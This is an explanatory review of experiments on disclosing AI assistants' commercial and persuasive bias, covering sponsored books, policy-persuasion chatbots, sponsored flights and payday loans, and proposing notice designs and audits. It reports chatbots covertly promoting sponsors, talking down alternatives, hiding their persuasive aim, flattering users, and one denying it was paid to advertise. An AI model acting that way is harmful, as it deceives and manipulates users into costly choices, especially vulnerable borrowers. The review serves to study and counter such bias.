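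A study of whether a reasoning panel makes travellers more likely to book the recommended flight would need many more people than the exam study had. If 60% booked it without the panel and 66% with it, a relative rise of 10%, the researchers would need about 1,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

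## Do people discount an AI's advice when told that it is promoting something?

People discount an AI's advice when they know that it is promoting something, but how much depends heavily on what they learn and what they are deciding. In one 2026 experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels did not clearly change how often people chose promoted books. In another, people who read a chatbot's purpose and instructions changed their political opinions by about half as much as people who did not. Both experiments disclosed an interest instead of displaying reasoning, so they give a fairly direct estimate of d, the fraction of a noticed bias that readers remove.

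The answer already matters to companies that put advertisements in AI products. According to Maier and colleagues, Google extended advertising to its AI search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026.

### Choosing a book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to pick one book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles. They expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books participants saw as "sponsored". One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot, which ran on one of five leading models of the time and showed them five books per request.

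The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for each group. In one, it put the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In another, it strongly promoted the sponsored books without revealing that it was doing so. A third group got the same strong promotion, but read a warning that the chatbot would promote some books and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of them. For the last group, the chatbot was told to persuade people so subtly that they wouldn't notice.

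| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Kept the book instead of $1 | Kept it after the debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Hard sell | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Hard sell with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

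The neutral chatbot did not lead significantly more people to sponsored books than the search page did, so the persuasion came from what the chatbot wrote. The warning and labels lowered the share by 5.7 percentage points, but the plausible range for the effect, adjusted for the number of comparisons, runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. The researchers ran the hard sell without labels in January 2026 and the version with labels in February, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

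The labels did help people identify the promoted books. Salvi and colleagues asked participants which books the chatbot had favoured and calculated what share of their picks were sponsored, counting zero for anyone who had noticed no bias. This score rose from 17.9% without labels to 35.1% with them. That is still low for people who had read a warning, but some who saw the labels might have said they noticed no bias because an openly labelled promotion seemed fair.

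A label also covers only part of what the chatbot did. The chatbot added caveats to the unsponsored books far more often than to the sponsored ones, and its descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where it talked down the alternatives. A reader who sees "Sponsored" on one book has no reason to suspect the lukewarm description of the book next to it. Similarly, a label on the £230 flight would not warn the traveller that the assistant had been unfair to the £120 one.

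The chatbot used nearly the same tactics with and without labels, so there is no sign that disclosure made its advice more biased, as disclosure did with some human advisers. It did occasionally present sponsorship as a sign of quality. A hard sell with labels also swayed more people than subtle persuasion without them (55.5% against 40.7%). If the law required a label but did not limit persuasion, an operator could comply and still sell more than a rival that used subtle persuasion without a label.

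### What people did after the debriefing

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Most people in every group took the money. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again.

In the group that got the hard sell without labels, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book switched to the money after the debriefing. With labels, 23 of about 155 did. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people learned more from the debriefing than from the labels. If the labels had already led people to allow for the promotion, fewer should have switched. Their explanation is plausible, but so few people switched that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

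It is less clear that the persuasion harmed anyone. Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, those books were no worse than the others on average, and participants didn't pay for them. After the debriefing, people who had used a persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as people who had used the search page. Someone who saw the label, found the book appealing and chose it anyway made no obvious mistake. People who fully discounted the persuasion would have chosen sponsored books no more often than with the neutral chatbot, but they would have gained little by doing so.

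The experiment therefore measures how far disclosure reduces influence, but provides little evidence of how far it prevents a loss. Following a sponsored recommendation costs the traveller an extra £110, which gives them a much better reason to resist it than the experiment's participants had.

### Changing one's mind about a policy

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a far more detailed disclosure. Each of 1,500 UK adults rated their support for one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot that argued for the policy, and rated their support again. The researchers chose policies on which an earlier study had found people relatively easy to persuade. They presented the conversation as campaign outreach and instructed the chatbot to argue with facts and evidence without revealing its goal.

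A third of the participants saw no disclosure. Another third saw a card before the conversation, with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a statement that they were about to talk to a chatbot. The rest saw the same card with added text that began "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The added text named the position the chatbot would defend, quoted its instructions, described its methods and revealed that the chatbot was instructed to hide its aim. People had to stay on either card for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the main point during the conversation. The chatbot had no information about which card a person had seen, so it could not adapt to that.

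| | No disclosure | AI label | AI label, purpose and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the policy, in points | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Remembered the disclosure correctly | n/a | 97.8% | 79.1% |
| Openly disagreed with the chatbot | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The AI label made practically no difference. Disclosing the purpose and instructions reduced the shift by about 6.8 points (uncertainty range 4.4 to 9.2), after adjusting for people's initial views. The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies.

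People who knew the chatbot's purpose wrote slightly more messages than people without a disclosure (3.4 against 3.0), so they did not escape its influence by leaving early. They also reported looking harder for flaws in its arguments. They found the conversation more manipulative and the chatbot less likeable, but were not significantly angrier.

They also thought worse of the campaign and supported stronger penalties for organisations that use such methods. This could deter some campaigns from using a persuasive chatbot, but it also gives the others a good reason to disclose no more than they have to.

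Here too, people who changed their views less did not necessarily judge better. Learning a true and relevant fact about a policy should sometimes change a person's mind. The researchers chose these policies because people were easy to persuade about them, not because the policies were bad, so we can't tell whether a shift of 6 points or 13 was closer to the right amount.

### What Article 50 requires

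The AI label in this experiment follows the approach of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of chatbots and other AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. The law firm William Fry describes a narrow exception for cases where this is obvious. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

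The article also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and notices about deepfakes, AI-generated publications on matters of public interest, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. None of these requirements concerns who pays for a recommendation or what the operator has asked the AI to promote.

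A booking assistant could therefore satisfy Article 50 with a prominent AI badge and still favour the £230 flight. Other laws may apply, such as the EU rules on paid search rankings. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the EU's regulation on political advertising is a better model, though it does not cover chatbots. It requires advertisements to state who sponsored them and to explain how any personal data was used to target people.

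An AI label tells most chatbot users something they already know. In the experiment, 98% of the people who saw no label still knew that they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% mistakenly remembered seeing a label. Learning that the adviser was an AI would not have helped people discount its advice either. They need a reason to think that the advice leans in a particular direction, and impartial and sponsored assistants carry the same label. Labels may be more useful for pictures or articles that people could mistake for human work.

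### Why did one disclosure work better?

The results of the two experiments are closer than "no significant effect" and "cut in half" suggest. The hard sell raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 34.4 points over the neutral chatbot. The warning and labels removed 5.7 of those points, or about 17%. Taken on its own, that comparison has a margin of error from slightly below zero to about 37%. The detailed card removed about 54% of the chatbot's influence on policy views, with a margin from roughly 35% to 73%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 17% and 54%, but the labels may well have helped a little.

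In both experiments, people could learn which way the AI was pushing them, so that doesn't explain the gap. The card named the policy, and the labels marked the books that the chatbot was promoting.

A third experiment supports the view that knowing which way an AI leans is not enough. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner above the conversation warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." They trusted the chatbot slightly less and found it less objective, but the warning did not significantly reduce their conviction that they had been in the right or increase their willingness to apologise or make amends. A longer warning, which added that such flattery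 harms relationships and well-being, did no better. The results are compatible with a small benefit, but not with one as large, in standard deviations, as the detailed card's effect on policy views.

How specific the disclosure was probably matters more. "May agree with you" describes a general tendency, which readers can easily assume doesn't apply to their own case. A warning that a chatbot will promote some books doesn't indicate how hard it will try. The detailed card described the conversation the person was about to have and made clear that the chatbot's main goal was to persuade them. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the purpose, methods and secrecy together, so it is unclear which of these made people more sceptical, and the chatbot's orders to hide its aim may have alarmed them more than the aim itself.

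The type of decision may matter as much as the wording. People in the policy experiment had just rated their own opinion, so they could discount the chatbot's arguments by staying close to that rating. Few book buyers had an earlier opinion of five unfamiliar novels to return to. In the study of personal conflicts, people did have an earlier opinion, but the chatbot was flattering it, so returning to it didn't help.

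A choice between products can also hide discounting that a scale would detect. Suppose a reader would normally rate one book 6 out of 10 and another 7, and the chatbot's praise raises the first to 10. If the reader removes half of that increase, the first book still scores 8, and the reader still chooses it. They have discounted the advice by 50% but made the same choice as if they hadn't discounted it. This can't account for the whole gap, because 39% of people resisted the hard sell even without labels, and others must have come close. But it does mean that the 17% probably underestimates how much people changed their opinion of the books.

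To tell these explanations apart, researchers could repeat the book experiment with a card that quotes the chatbot's instruction to "strongly nudge" people towards sponsored products. They could also ask participants to rate every book as well as choose one, and make the sponsored books more expensive so that following the chatbot had a cost. If the card worked no better than the labels, the type of decision would be the more likely explanation.

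### Labels that people don't see

The experiments also differ in how much attention the disclosure got, because nobody could skip the detailed card, while an ordinary advertising label is easier to miss. For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked products into its answers, and 179 people used it for tasks such as planning a weekend trip or writing a cover letter. Some of them saw a "Sponsored" link, modelled on the labels in Google's search results, that opened a notice about the advertising. *Ads That Talk Back*, a presentation of the same study, reports that only 51.7% of them noticed the link and hardly anyone clicked it.

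People rated answers from the stronger of the study's two models as more helpful and credible when they contained unlabelled advertisements than when they contained none. Some people mistook the advertisers' links for references. Ratings were lower when the advertisements were labelled, but each group had only about 30 people, so these differences are uncertain. The study also did not measure whether people followed the advice, so it is more useful for estimating n, the share of readers who notice a disclosure, than for estimating d.

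Participants who did become suspicious often asked the chatbot instead of clicking on the link. One asked whether it was being paid to advertise, and it said no. Some models also leave sponsors out of their answers, so people can't rely on a chatbot to disclose what a label omits.

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) surveyed 48 people, who said they would accept advertisements in chatbot answers only on certain conditions, including clear disclosure. If half of them then overlook the label, it may reassure people more than it protects them.

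### A better estimate of d

A disclosure removes a share n·d of the influence, averaged over everyone who could have seen it. This share is about 0.17 for the labelled books and 0.54 for the detailed card. To find d alone, we need to know how many people noticed the disclosure.

Of the people shown the detailed card, 79.1% remembered it correctly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the card reduced the shift by 8.6 points among people who remembered it because they had seen it, which is about 65% of the shift with the AI label alone. This assumes that the card had no effect on people who forgot it. For the books, d among people who noticed the labels would be 0.17 if everyone noticed them, and about 0.42 if only the 39.9% who reported a bias did. Both values are very rough because the 17% is uncertain.

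The earlier value of 0.5, from the experiments with coins and houses, was probably too high for this purpose because it included discounting that happened even without disclosure. Disclosure removed only about 28% of the remaining bias for coins and 14% for houses. The result for the labelled books fits this range well, but the result for the detailed card does not.

Putting both values of n·d into the condition for protection gives new minimums for f·s, the share of biases that summaries have to mention.

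| Rise in reliance (t) | If a mention works like the labels (n·d = 0.17) | If it works like the detailed card (n·d = 0.54) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 9% |
| 15% | 77% | 24% |

A reasoning summary that mentions a commission would share features with both the card and the labels. "The operator earns a commission on the £230 flight and asked me to favour that airline" is almost as specific as the card, because it reveals an instruction behind this particular recommendation. But it would appear in a panel that many people never open, with no ten-second wait, and often after they have read the recommendation. The column for labels is therefore probably the safer guide to how most users would respond.

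Both columns leave out the cost of discounting good advice, which none of these experiments measured.

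## Which ways of showing reasoning help people discount bias?

People seem to discount bias best when the display gives them something to weigh against the recommendation, such as a link they can check, a well-timed warning or a second answer from an adviser with nothing to gain. Changing when the reasoning appears, or showing it as a diagram, has not clearly improved people's judgement. Researchers have tested few of these designs on advice biased by a sponsor.

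The designs act on different parts of the condition for protection, including b, the display's effect on the bias in the advice itself.

| Design | What it mainly changes | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Showing reasoning at once, after a delay or on request | n, t | Factual answers with sound or flawed reasoning |
| Stating how certain the model is | t | Factual answers with sound or flawed reasoning |
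| Drawing the trace as a diagram | s, n | Three short problems |
| Linking to sources | t | Right and wrong factual answers |
| Asking readers to decide first | t | Right and wrong advice about food |
| Warning readers during the conversation | n, d | A chatbot that steered its users |
| Asking the model to compare the options | b | Sponsored flights, without human readers |
| Offering a second opinion | b, d | Human advisers with a conflict of interest |
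| Naming who benefits | f, s, d | Human advisers, sponsored books, a persuasive chatbot |
| Adding the answer without the sponsor's instruction | Replaces f·s | None of these studies |

### Timing, tone and layout

An assistant can show its reasoning immediately, after a pause, or only when the user clicks a button. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested these formats on 68 people who checked simple facts, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. People accepted the AI's answer 89% of the time with instant reasoning, 95% with delayed reasoning and 88% with reasoning on request. These differences could be due to chance, and with only 22 or 23 people per format, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Every format offered some reasoning, so t can't be estimated from this study.

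Timing costs little to change, but if the reasoning stays behind a button, the commission needs a place outside it.

Tone had a clearer effect. The researchers ended some explanations with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. People accepted the answer 96% of the time after a confident sentence, 91% with no such sentence and 84% after a doubtful one. A company can therefore raise or lower t with a few words. But doubt also makes people more cautious about good answers, and a model can have high confidence that the £230 flight is 20 minutes shorter. Summaries would lose almost nothing if they left out general claims of confidence.

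Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *ReTrace*, tried to make long traces easier to read. In their system, a second model divides the trace into phases and briefly summarizes each one. The system shows them as boxes or as a timeline, with links to the original text. In a test with 18 people, participants described the model's strategy better with either diagram than with the raw trace (a median score of 1.5 out of 2, against 1). They got no better at judging whether the answer was correct, but 17 of the 18 could already do this with the raw trace.

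Such a display provides both the summary and the trace, so it can keep every mention of a commission (s = 1). However, a second model still writes the summary, and only people who already suspect something are likely to open the trace and find the mention. A permanent box for outside influences might help, but this is untested, and an empty box would falsely reassure users whenever the trace left out the commission.

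### Links and visible contradictions

Links to sources helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, while explanations helped only with right answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, adding links to a bare answer raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. With both links and an explanation, people accepted 79.9% of right answers and 76.9% of wrong ones. The links roughly cancelled the harm explanations did when the answer was wrong, and the benefit for right answers remained.

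For wrong answers, links alone gave a t of about −13%, and this did not depend on the AI mentioning anything about itself. People spent about 30 seconds longer on a wrong answer when it came with links.

A link to the current fares would show the traveller the £110 difference, though not the commission. But an operator could link only to the sponsoring airline, whereas the researchers picked their links at random from a search tool's results.

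Visible contradictions also helped. One wrong answer stated that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not added them deliberately, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

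Sun and colleagues recommend that companies check reasoning for contradictions before displaying it. This is good advice if the company then corrects the answer, but if it only rewrites the reasoning, it removes a warning that helps people reject bad answers. Contradictions can also lead people to reject correct answers. In the Miami example, the answer was right even when the reasoning placed the city in California.

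### Deciding first

Some designs, called cognitive forcing functions, make people think before they can accept an AI's advice, for example by asking them to make their own decision first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several of these on a task in which people had to find the ingredient that contributed the most carbohydrate to a meal and choose a replacement with a similar flavour.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 48% of the time with a forcing function and 64% with an ordinary explanation. On the stricter measure, which also counted the replacement ingredient, the difference in over-reliance between the two designs could be due to chance. Performance across all meals was about the same with either design. People without AI did best on the meals the AI got wrong, finding the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% with a forcing function and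 8% with an explanation.

The forcing functions made the system seem more complex, and they did not help everyone equally. Over-reliance on the wrong ingredient fell from 77% to 57% among people who enjoy demanding thinking and from 50% to 37% among the others, though the second drop could be due to chance. A design that works mainly for the first group may fail to protect many of the people who need it.

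Later evidence is mixed. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing functions may have made people more likely to follow a machine uncritically. In the hiring study described earlier, everyone decided before seeing the AI's recommendation, yet they still discounted its bias less when its reasoning was visible.

A booking site could list both flights, ask the traveller to choose one and only then show the assistant's recommendation. The traveller would see the £120 fare before reading any case against it. But many people use an assistant to avoid this work. A short pause would take less effort and may help somewhat. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI advice about medical symptoms, cites an experiment in which people disagreed with wrong predictions more often when they had 25 seconds instead of 10.

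### A warning from outside

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested warnings from a separate program that monitors the conversation. An animated dog sits beside the chat and barks when the program detects manipulation, such as flattery or bias towards a brand. In their experiment, 150 people planned a week in Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at ten fixed points. At one point, it praised a hotel in two or three sentences and described a cheaper, higher-rated rival in one plain sentence.

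Without a warning, people followed the steering 71.7% of the time. A warning they could dismiss reduced this to 53.7%. When they had to write a reply to the warning before continuing, they followed the steering 63.0% of the time, which was not significantly different from either of the other rates. Teaching people about manipulation before the conversation made no significant difference.

The warnings changed what people did without clearly making them more aware. Across the experiment, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message, and those who received warnings did not report significantly more awareness afterwards. Surveys that ask users whether they noticed a bias may underestimate n. The 18-point fall doesn't directly measure n·d, because people would have accepted some of the suggestions without any steering.

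A separate monitor examines the answer, so it can catch lopsided praise even when the reasoning trace doesn't mention a sponsor. It would have difficulty detecting a commission behind an evenly worded recommendation. Another drawback is that people tend to stop noticing warnings they see repeatedly. The study had about 30 people in each group, so the result needs repeating on a larger scale.

### Asking for a comparison

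Users can also change the answer by changing what they ask. Maier and colleagues added one of four short requests to the customer's message in the sponsored-flight experiment. The table shows how often the models then recommended the sponsored flight.

| Added request | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |
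| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight and don't discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |

The request for a table nearly eliminated the sponsored recommendations, so b was close to zero. But the paper's title, *Just Ask for a Table*, overstates the evidence for the table's effect. The same request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and this instruction worked almost as well without a table. The result mainly shows that models follow clear instructions. To isolate the table's effect, the researchers would have to request a table without telling the model how to choose a flight.

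The customer's message contained both flights, so the model could not leave one out. A real assistant searches for flights itself and could present the expensive ones in a neutral table while omitting cheaper ones.

A table still lets a person see the same facts about every option, an advantage the experiment did not measure. In the book experiment, the chatbot added more caveats to the unsponsored books, which is harder to do in a column of prices. The main drawback is that users have to know to ask for a table. An operator could provide one by default, but an operator that earns commissions has little reason to.

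### A second opinion

A doubtful traveller could ask another assistant, just as people have long sought second opinions on advice from doctors and financial advisers. But this option can make the first adviser's advice worse. *Conflicted advice and second opinions* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2015) reports four experiments on advisers with a conflict of interest. Their advice was more biased when they knew that a client could consult someone else. The bias increased when they knew that the second opinion was of low quality, and decreased when they knew that it was good and easy to get.

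The researchers suggest that a second adviser can give the first an excuse. If clients can check the advice elsewhere, the first adviser may feel less responsible for them and treat the relationship as purely commercial. A good second opinion could also expose the first adviser, who might then lose business or be embarrassed.

The company that writes a model's instructions, unlike the model itself, might use the offer of a second opinion as an excuse for biased advice. It could add a small link to another assistant, see that hardly anyone clicks it, and feel freer to promote its sponsor. A second recommendation on the same screen would be harder to exploit this way. Sah and Loewenstein describe an earlier experiment in which some people saw only advice from someone with a conflict of interest, while others saw it next to advice from someone without one. The second group said they would be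 much less likely to take the conflicted advice.

The second assistant has to be independent, with no stake in the booking and no access to the first assistant's rationale, which could influence its answer. Even then, the two models may share a bias from similar training. Disagreement also takes time to resolve. *What's the Difference?* cites evidence that people took longer to decide when a peer's second opinion often contradicted the AI.

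### Saying who benefits

The provider could take a statement about the commission directly from the operator's instructions instead of relying on the model to mention it. Then f and s would both be 1 for any influence written in those instructions. The wording matters too, since the card that quoted the policy chatbot's instructions roughly halved the chatbot's influence.

A useful statement would include who benefits, which option they want the reader to choose, and how much that option would cost the reader (£110 for the traveller).

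People may take disclosure as a sign of honesty. Taha and Petrocelli (2015), in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, found that people discounted conflicted advice more when advisers also said that the law required them to reveal the conflict. Where such a law exists, mentioning it could raise d with almost no effort.

The main drawback of disclosing an interest is that people also trust honest advisers less. Sah and Feiler found that this loss of trust can be smaller if people learn that the conflict arose from something outside the adviser's control. They also found that disclosure increases trust when advisers recommend something against their own interests.

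A notice is more useful when it names the flight that earns the site a commission. If the assistant recommends the £120 flight and the notice says the site earns a commission only on the £230 one, the traveller has more reason to believe the recommendation. A vague notice such as "We may earn commission on some bookings" makes good and bad recommendations look equally suspicious.

### Adding the answer without the sponsor

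The provider could go further and show what the assistant would have recommended without the operator's request. None of the studies described here tests this idea, although such a test may exist elsewhere. It could work as follows:

1. The provider identifies the commercial instruction in the system prompt.
2. It runs the same request without that instruction, using the same list of flights and the same model.
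3. It repeats both versions several times.
4. If the usual recommendation changes, the traveller sees both answers and the reason for the difference.

The paired answer does not rely on the model's account of itself, so it could reveal the bias even if the trace contained only fares and durations. The share of biased answers for which the comparison reveals a difference would replace f·s in the condition. If this share were 90% and readers responded as they did to the labels on books (n·d = 0.17), the display would remove about 15% of the bias and protect readers if it raised their reliance by less than about 18%. If summaries mentioned only 42% of the biases, as in the invented audit example, the limit would be about 8%.

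Readers might also correct more of the bias, because they could choose the other answer instead of guessing how far to adjust. When the two answers match, the display could keep readers from needlessly distrusting a good recommendation.

*Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest published proposal. It addresses companies that write web pages and reviews so that AI assistants will find them and recommend the companies' products. Among other measures, it proposes an "Alternative evidence" button that would show users the results of a separate search for the same question.

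Their concern also points to biases that a paired answer would miss. If promotional web pages or training have biased the model, both versions will contain the bias, and their agreement will be falsely reassuring. The same is true if the operator removes cheaper flights before the model receives the list. An operator could also disguise its request, for instance by telling the assistant to favour a kind of seat that only the sponsor offers.

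Repeated runs are necessary because small changes can affect an answer by chance. When Wen and colleagues reworded 30 questions, Google's Gemini models cited a different set of websites every time. Running each request 20 times would be slow and expensive, so a provider might test common routes in advance or check a random sample of conversations. The provider would have to do the comparison itself, since an operator that profits from the bias could invent a favourable result.

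### The flight recommendation, redesigned

An ordinary summary of the recommendation might read:

> I found two non-stop flights from Manchester to Lisbon, both with a cabin bag. I recommended the faster one, which saves you 20 minutes.

A redesigned version, with invented test results, could read:

> This site earns a commission on the £230 flight and has told the assistant to favour that airline. It costs £110 more than the other non-stop flight and is 20 minutes shorter. Without the site's instruction, the assistant recommended the £120 flight in 19 of 20 tests.

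The first sentence gives the traveller a reason to be suspicious and the direction of the bias. The second describes what they would gain and lose by following the advice. Only the third indicates that the commission probably determined the recommendation.

The notice describes the assistant in the third person because, in the lottery experiments, people followed bad advice less often when they learned of the adviser's conflict of interest from a note than when the adviser told them. It should appear above the booking button, so that travellers see it without opening a panel, and both flights should be equally easy to book. Free cancellation for a day would also give travellers time to reconsider, as some participants in those experiments did.

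The redesigned notice takes more space and could put people off a flight that suits them. Someone with a tight connection, for example, may be happy to pay £110 to arrive 20 minutes earlier. Researchers could test the notice on a fourth group in the flight experiment proposed earlier, and compare how much money it saves people with how often it leads them to reject good recommendations.

### Removing the conflict, or checking the answers

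All these displays leave the sponsor's influence in place. An operator could remove it by refusing commissions, or by charging every airline the same fee per booking so that it earns no more from one flight than another. It could also keep its commercial agreements out of the assistant's instructions. These measures would benefit all travellers equally, whether or not they read a notice.

Telling the model to serve only the customer is a weaker measure. With the sponsorship still in its instructions, GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of Maier and colleagues' trials. Adding the instruction to serve only the customer reduced this to 26%. When the customer asked for a table and the cheapest acceptable flight, the rate fell to zero.

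Commissions may fund an assistant that is free to use, so without them the operator might have to charge travellers or sell labelled advertisements beside the answer. Removing commissions also would not remove other biases, including the tendency to recommend expensive flights to people who seem wealthy.

Outsiders can look for such patterns by auditing assistants' answers. Wen and colleagues suggest sending a varied set of questions to working assistants daily for two weeks and then weekly. They estimate this could cost as little as $50 to $300. For flights, auditors could choose routes with two similar options and count how often the assistant recommends the more expensive one. They should pose as both richer and poorer customers, and compare the results with those of an assistant that earns no commission.

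Unlike an audit of summaries, this requires neither the summary nor the trace. It can also reveal patterns that an individual traveller can't see. One recommendation for a £230 flight could be a reasonable judgement about time, but 80 out of 100 such recommendations would be hard to explain that way if an impartial assistant made only 20.

An audit cannot prove why the pattern exists, and an operator might recognise the auditors' questions and answer them more fairly. An audit also protects travellers only if someone acts on the results, for example by fining the operator or publishing a ranking. The results could also improve the notice, which could then state the share of recommendations that the commission changes.

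### How much should depend on the reader?

The case for relying on readers is that they know things nobody else does. An auditor can't tell whether 20 minutes matters to a particular traveller, and a rule that always favoured the cheapest flight would serve some people badly. Displays can also provide some protection before regulators agree on a rule or auditors find a pattern. Wen and colleagues consider the objection that commercial labels will often be wrong and will reduce trust in accurate answers. They reply that companies should label only clear signals, such as a link that earns commission, and that hiding commercial influence from everyone would be worse.

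But the people who most need protection may be the least able to use a disclosure. In another experiment, Maier and colleagues instructed models to promote payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans, and the user was in financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted such a loan in all 200 trials, and the ten open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000.

Maier and colleagues argue that someone with an urgent bill can't shop around, so neither better knowledge of AI nor comparison sites would help. That may be too pessimistic, because they tested the four added requests only on flights. A table showing the total cost of each borrowing option might have changed the advice. But the borrower would have to think of asking for the table, and would then need an affordable alternative.

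How much we rely on a display should therefore depend on the stakes and the reader's circumstances. Overlooking a notice about a flight costs £110, while overlooking one about a loan could leave someone in debt for months. For harmful products, banning the promotion and auditing for it makes more sense than hoping a borrower notices a sentence. Displays are better suited to choices that would depend on the reader even without the sponsor's influence, such as whether to pay more for a shorter flight.
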